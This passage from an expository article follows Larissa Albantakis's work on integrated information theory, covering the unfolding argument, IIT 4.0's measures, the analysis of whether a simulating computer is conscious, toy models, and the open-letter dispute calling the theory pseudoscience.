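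IIT's developers already knew that systems with identical activity could differ in how integrated they were. In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008), four interacting units count from 0 to 15, and four isolated units produce the same pattern using internal memories up to eight steps long. The 2019 study used no such memories, covered every reversible system of its size, and traced the differences in integration to particular groups of units.

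Albantakis and Tononi use an example to show what they mean by information that a system has about itself. Unit C copies the previous state of unit M, and unit X turns on if M and C were different. When C and X are both on, M must previously have been on and C off. An observer can deduce that C was off, but nothing inside the system responds to that fact by itself, so they do not count it. This rule comes from IIT. Someone who rejects the theory can agree that the systems have different structures but deny that the difference matters to consciousness.

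The difference can affect behaviour, however. Albantakis and Tononi point out that replacing an agent's network with another that has an equivalent internal cycle will typically change how the agent acts, unless its environment changes too. By contrast, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) describes three devices that could each count eight coins at a tollbooth before opening the gate. They have the same inputs, outputs and global dynamics but different causal structures, so according to IIT they differ in consciousness.

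### The unfolding argument

Critics see this result as a reason to reject the theory. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) start from a mathematical fact that IIT's supporters accept. Any recurrent network can be "unfolded" into a feedforward network that produces the same outputs from the same inputs, to any desired accuracy, though it may need far more units. Experiments on consciousness rely on people's reports, which are outputs, so the unfolded network would give the same results as the original in every such experiment, although its Φ is zero. Doerig and colleagues also rule out using brain activity as an independent sign of consciousness, because the link between the two is what a theory has to explain. They conclude that IIT is false if it allows that the unfolded network could be conscious, and untestable if it doesn't.

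Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, extended the problem to most current theories. In their "substitution argument", a test compares the experience that a theory predicts from a system's internal workings with the experience that an experimenter infers from its reports. If the prediction and the inference are independent, someone could replace the internal workings without changing the reports. This would change the prediction but not the inference, so the theory would be wrong about at least one of the two systems. If the reports fully determine the prediction, the prediction and the inference always match, and no experiment could refute the theory. Kleiner and Hoel blame the field's reliance on reports, not IIT in particular.

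Albantakis answered an earlier version of the substitution argument in a blog post, "Unfolding the Substitution Argument", on 14 September 2020. She returned to the debate in a book chapter, *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025). Her main point is that reports are not evidence by themselves. Healthy adults know from their own experience that they are conscious, so researchers can trust their reports. An unfolded network would produce the same words without this basis for trust, so its reports could not refute a theory. Usher, Negro and colleagues make a similar proposal in *When philosophical nuance matters* (2023), which Albantakis reviewed for the journal. They propose restricting the range of systems on which the science is built rather than its methods.

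This answers the claim that a robot with the right outputs would automatically falsify IIT, but it gives no way to find out whether the robot is conscious. It also has trouble with another of Doerig and colleagues' examples, in which surgeons replace the sound-processing areas of someone's brain with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient is still an adult human who can report, and still says that the rain sounds lovely. If IIT implies that the experience of sound has gone, Albantakis would have to say that the patient's reports became unreliable after the operation, and the only reason to believe that would be the theory itself. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) similarly argue that IIT leaves consciousness with no influence on what people say,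 which would undermine the reports of experience on which the theory's axioms rest.

Albantakis notes in her reply that researchers can still test some of IIT's predictions on people. For example, IIT predicts that changing the connections within the part of the brain that supports consciousness should change experience even if neural activity stays the same. A positive result would favour IIT over theories based only on neural activity, but it would not show that causal structure matters apart from function, because new connections also change how the brain would respond to other inputs. Doerig and colleagues accept that Φ may be a good marker of consciousness in humans, but they attribute this to the efficiency of recurrent wiring, the same advantage that integrated brains had in the animat experiments.

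## Her own laboratory, IIT 4.0 and the question of conscious computers, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Albantakis, now a tenure-track assistant professor, opened the 4C Computational Psychiatry Lab in the department where she had worked with Tononi for ten years. The four Cs appear to be causation, complexity, consciousness and cognition, which the lab studies together.

The 4C Computational Psychiatry Lab mainly studies schizophrenia, a disorder of thought with varied symptoms that involves many areas of the brain. Brain regions are strongly connected, so a local fault can disturb activity everywhere, and a scan that shows widespread abnormalities doesn't reveal where they began. Most computational research in psychiatry describes average differences between patients and healthy people. The lab wants to fit a model of the whole brain to each patient's data and use it to predict how that patient would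 respond to a drug, brain stimulation or a change in behaviour.

The lab also plans to apply Albantakis's work on actual causation to brain recordings. It would trace an action back through earlier brain states to find out whether the action started inside the brain or with something the person saw or heard. So far the lab reports having done this only in simulated agents with small, evolved networks. The next step is to use recordings from healthy people and patients. This is hard because the original method needs the probability of every possible transition between states, so the lab is developing more practical measures. The lab's department can stimulate a brain with magnetic pulses while recording the response, which gives better evidence about causes than recording alone.

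Albantakis also writes for general readers on her blog, Consciousness Realist. In early 2022 the lab's website featured two of her posts, *Of small and large networks and their capacity for consciousness* and a review of *Being You* by the neuroscientist Anil Seth.

### A new version of the theory

Albantakis is the first of sixteen authors on *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, which *PLOS Computational Biology* published in October 2023. The first eight authors contributed equally, and Tononi is the corresponding author. The paper combines several changes that members of the group had worked out since the 2014 version.

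IIT 4.0 changes the theory's starting properties, or axioms. Existence is now a "zeroth" axiom, placed before the others, and a new axiom, intrinsicality, states that every experience exists for itself and not for an outside observer. The matching requirement is that a conscious system must affect itself and be affected by itself. Information, integration and exclusion remain. Composition now comes last and covers the parts of an experience and the relations between them.

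In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) doubt that the exclusion axiom is as self-evident as the other axioms. They consider it a reasonable assumption, but think introspection alone doesn't make it obvious.

The new version also replaces the earth mover's distance, which compared whole probability distributions. The new measure, called intrinsic difference, concerns one particular state at a time. A 2020 paper led by Leonardo Barbosa, with Albantakis among the co-authors, had introduced it. For a system's effect on its own future, the formula is

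intrinsic information = p × log₂(p/q),

where p is the probability of a certain next state given the present state, and q is its probability when the present state is unknown. The system's effect is the next state with the highest score.

A unit that always copies its input scores 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1. If it copies correctly only three times in four, it scores 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5), or about 0.44. For two such unreliable units taken together, the score for both copying correctly is 0.66. It rises to 0.74 for three or four units and falls to 0.69 for five. Each extra unit makes the joint state more informative but also less likely to occur. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which effective information uses, would simply keep growing as units were added. Under the new measure, a bigger system doesn't automatically score higher. (These units don't interact, so they would have no integrated information.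 The example shows only how the measure behaves.)

In the 2014 version, Φ was used both to identify the conscious part of a system and to measure how conscious it was. IIT 4.0 uses a separate quantity, system integrated information (φₛ), to identify the complex, the set of units that is conscious. Φ still measures how conscious the complex is, and is now the sum of the φ values of the distinctions (the new name for concepts) and relations in its causal structure. Distinctions are related when their causes or effects overlap on the same units. In experience, the corresponding relations would include a body lying on a bed and the bed standing in a room.

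Relations add greatly to the total because so many combinations of distinctions can overlap. Tononi and Boly (2025) note in *Integrated Information Theory* that Φ can grow double-exponentially with the number of units. Values from the two versions are therefore not comparable, and a four-unit system can now have a Φ in the hundreds.

The treatment of relations came from Andrew Haun and Tononi's work on why visual space feels extended. In a grid of neighbouring units, every connected patch makes its own distinction, but a set of separate patches makes none because it can be split without cutting a connection. The patches overlap in the same pattern as the spots a person can pick out in their visual field. Barrett and colleagues consider this a notable achievement that no other major theory has matched.

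Also in 2023, Albantakis, Robert Prentner and Ian Durham published "Computing the integrated information of a quantum mechanism", which extends part of the formalism to quantum systems.

### A computer that copies four logic gates

IIT 4.0 provided the tools to analyze whether computers could be conscious, a question that IIT's developers had so far answered only informally. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch had compared a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space around the computer running it. They accepted that the computer itself is real, but suspected that it would break up into many tiny complexes, because each component in a digital circuit connects to only a few others. The comparison won't persuade a functionalist, who may think that consciousness is more like arithmetic, where simulating a calculation means performing it.

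Graham Findlay, a member of the Wisconsin group, presented an early version of a formal analysis at a 2019 symposium. The work became part of a three-year project led by Tononi, according to the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *Estimate Integrated Information for Computer Architectures*. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues released the full result in December 2024 as *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* and revised it in March 2025. Albantakis is third of the seven authors, followed by Isaac David, Mayner, Koch and Tononi.

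Their target is a system of four on/off units, P, Q, R and S, which influence one another directly. They designed a simple stored-program computer that simulates it. Four registers hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S. Other registers hold the program, a table that gives the target's next state for each current state. A multiplexer uses the current state to look up the next one in the table. A buffer holds this result until a clock signal lets the four registers update. The cycle repeats indefinitely, taking the computer through the same sequence of states as the target.

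| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates needed for each step of the sequence | 1 | 8 |
| Integration of the whole system (φₛ) | Above zero | Zero |
| Complexes | 1, containing all four units | 24 small ones |
| Φ | 391.25 | At most 6 in each complex |

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, reports the value for the target. The other results are in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025), an essay Albantakis co-wrote with Marshall, Findlay and colleagues.

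The two systems do the same thing in different ways. In the target, each unit's next state depends directly on other units. In the computer, the registers that stand for P and Q influence each other only through shared parts, and the rules that connect them are stored as data. A clock also normally drives the registers without receiving anything back, and under IIT such a one-way connection is enough to make the whole system reducible. Marshall and colleagues attribute the low values to such bottlenecks.

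Reprogramming the computer changes its stored data but not its wiring. Findlay and colleagues reprogrammed it to simulate a second target (W, X, Y and Z), which follows Rule 110, a simple updating rule that can in principle be used for any computation. The second target's causal structure was very different from the first's, but the computer's causal structure hardly changed.

IIT allows a coarser description of a system to count if it has more integrated information, so an engineer might object that individual gates are the wrong level to analyse. Perhaps someone could group the 117 units into four boxes that update once every eight steps and behave just like P, Q, R and S. Marshall and colleagues reply that a box counts as a unit only if it is itself integrated. Marshall, Mayner, Albantakis and Tononi had set out this requirement in a 2024 preprint, "Intrinsic units", because an integrated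 whole can't consist of parts that lack integration. The computer's parts don't group into suitable boxes. Much of the argument depends on this rule, because if observers could draw the boxes freely, they might find the target's structure inside the computer.

Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate a person's behaviour, and possibly even the neurons in their brain, without having that person's experience. Their calculation covers a machine of 117 units, and they extend the result to larger machines by arguing that engineers can enlarge the design indefinitely without removing its bottlenecks. The chips that run current AI have thousands of processors working in parallel. The small model doesn't represent this parallelism, so the result applies to those chips only if they have similar bottlenecks.

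The conclusion also does not settle the question for other kinds of hardware. Neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, spread their processing over many connected parts and might form a large complex. Marshall and colleagues propose building a model of one, programming it to imitate a small target, and comparing the two causal structures. The model might have little structure, a rich structure unrelated to the target's, or one that resembles it. The calculation would be harder than for the conventional computer, whose bottlenecks keep Φ low but also allow mathematical shortcuts.

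*Only what exists can cause* (2022), a preprint on free will by Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, takes the result further. It describes the computer as an aggregate of "dust" that exists as a whole only for its users, and so cannot cause anything as a whole. This claim and the preprint's conclusion about free will both depend on IIT's view of what exists.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

The result contradicts computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations on any hardware is enough for consciousness. Functionalists often defend this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with electronic devices that respond to signals the same way. The person behaves normally throughout and keeps saying that colours look as vivid as ever. If the finished brain is unconscious, either experience disappeared with one particular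 neuron, which seems arbitrary, or it faded while the person sincerely denied any change. Functionalists find both hard to believe and conclude that the experience remains. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses versions of this thought experiment against IIT's treatment of simulated brains.

IIT's answer depends on how the new devices are built and connected. In *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), Albantakis and Tononi write that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Replacing each neuron with a device that preserves this structure would therefore leave experience intact, but moving the neurons' work onto a conventional computer would not, even if the computer sent the right signals to the rest of the body.

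In an awkward intermediate case, each neuron is replaced by a device that contains a small conventional processor. The connections between the devices match those between the original neurons, but the way a processor is wired might keep its device from counting as a single unit under the rule about integrated units. Two brains with the same connections and responses could then differ in consciousness.

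So IIT avoids the puzzle for some replacements but has to accept it for others. A person whose brain was gradually replaced by a conventional computer would keep describing experiences that, according to the theory, had faded or gone. As with the patient who has a sound-processing implant, the theory itself would be the only reason to discount these descriptions.

Functionalists can also question whether the target and the computer are equivalent, since *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out that they have different algorithmic structures. A functionalist who cares about how a system computes, as well as what it outputs, could agree that the two differ in consciousness without accepting IIT. But functionalists would still disagree with IIT about a detailed brain simulation, because it could follow the brain's own steps.

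Albantakis thinks that building more capable AI won't settle the matter. In her 2025 chapter on toy models, she writes that the outcome will depend on how well each theory explains human consciousness, where people can compare its predictions with their own experience. Marshall, Albantakis and their colleagues warn that denying consciousness to machines that have it could create a class of enslaved sentient beings, and that attributing it to machines that lack it would divert care and resources to them.

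### What very small systems can show

The analysis of the computer uses a toy model, a method that the 2025 chapter defends. A toy model is a system deliberately simplified to keep only the features that are essential according to a theory. In physics, for example, the Ising model is a grid of points that each face up or down and influence their neighbours. Physicists use it to explain why a magnet suddenly loses its magnetism at a certain temperature. The toy models in IIT typically have three to six on/off units.

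Albantakis argues that such models force theorists to state exactly what their theory requires for consciousness. Her main contrast is with global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among specialised processes. Critics have pointed out that two outer neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace seem to meet this description. Supporters of the theory generally resist calling such a network conscious, but Albantakis finds no agreement on what it lacks. The theory also has no rule for deciding whether a smaller workspace inside a larger one would have its own experience.

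A theorist could avoid attributing consciousness to very simple systems by requiring a minimum size or living tissue. Albantakis considers such a requirement unscientific if it explains nothing and serves only to avoid an uncomfortable result. She holds that any complete theory must specify the simplest system that counts as conscious, and that its proponents must accept the consequences. IIT does specify this, which is why it attributes some experience to four logic gates.

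Aaronson rejects the theory because of consequences like this. In a 2014 blog post, he showed that IIT would count large, simple grids as highly conscious, which he found unbelievable. Tononi and Boly reply that intuition is a poor guide and that much of the cortex at the back of the brain, which they think supports consciousness, is organised in grids. This makes it reasonable to think that grids may be part of what supports human consciousness, but it doesn't show that a grid on its own would feel anything. Albantakis acknowledges that nobody can check whether a toy model is conscious. Toy models can reveal that a theory is vague or inconsistent, but evidence that it is true has to come from people.

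### The charge of pseudoscience

Whether IIT can get such evidence became a public dispute in September 2023, when more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented IIT as a leading, well-tested theory after an experiment comparing it with global workspace theory. In their view, the experiment tested predictions about brain activity that didn't depend on IIT's central claims. They also worried about what those claims might imply for coma patients, fetuses and AI.

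In 2025, critics writing as "IIT-Concerned" restated the case against IIT in a *Nature Neuroscience* paper, "What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?". The journal published a reply by Tononi, with Albantakis as second author, "Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?". In her chapter, Albantakis cites the reply to support her claims that IIT is testable and that it does not attribute consciousness to everything indiscriminately.

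One prediction of IIT under test is that neurons that are inactive but able to fire contribute to experience, while neurons prevented from firing do not. Neither group fires, so a theory based only on activity predicts no difference between them. Because such an experiment could count against IIT, it is hard to justify calling the theory's claims about the brain "pseudoscience". The experiment would not directly test the claim that the same rules apply to logic gates and computers.

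Barrett and colleagues, including Seth, similarly distinguish a "weak" IIT, used to look for signs of consciousness in brains, from a "strong" IIT, which identifies every experience with a causal structure. They credit the theory with inspiring the magnetic-pulse test that doctors now use to assess unresponsive patients, but note that the results fit weak IIT equally well. They also defend IIT against two common complaints, arguing that its form of panpsychism, the view that some form of consciousness is widespread in nature, is not a problem and that its supporters need not rank all conscious states on a single scale of Φ.

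Their criticisms concern the mathematics. Φ isn't well defined for real physical systems, and nobody has calculated it for one. Researchers instead compute proxies from brain recordings, and how far these are from the true value is unknown. The formalism also assumes separate units that change in discrete steps, whereas modern physics uses continuous fields. This limitation also affects the argument about computers, because Findlay and colleagues analysed a circuit diagram in which every unit is either on or off, while the voltages in a physical chip vary continuously.
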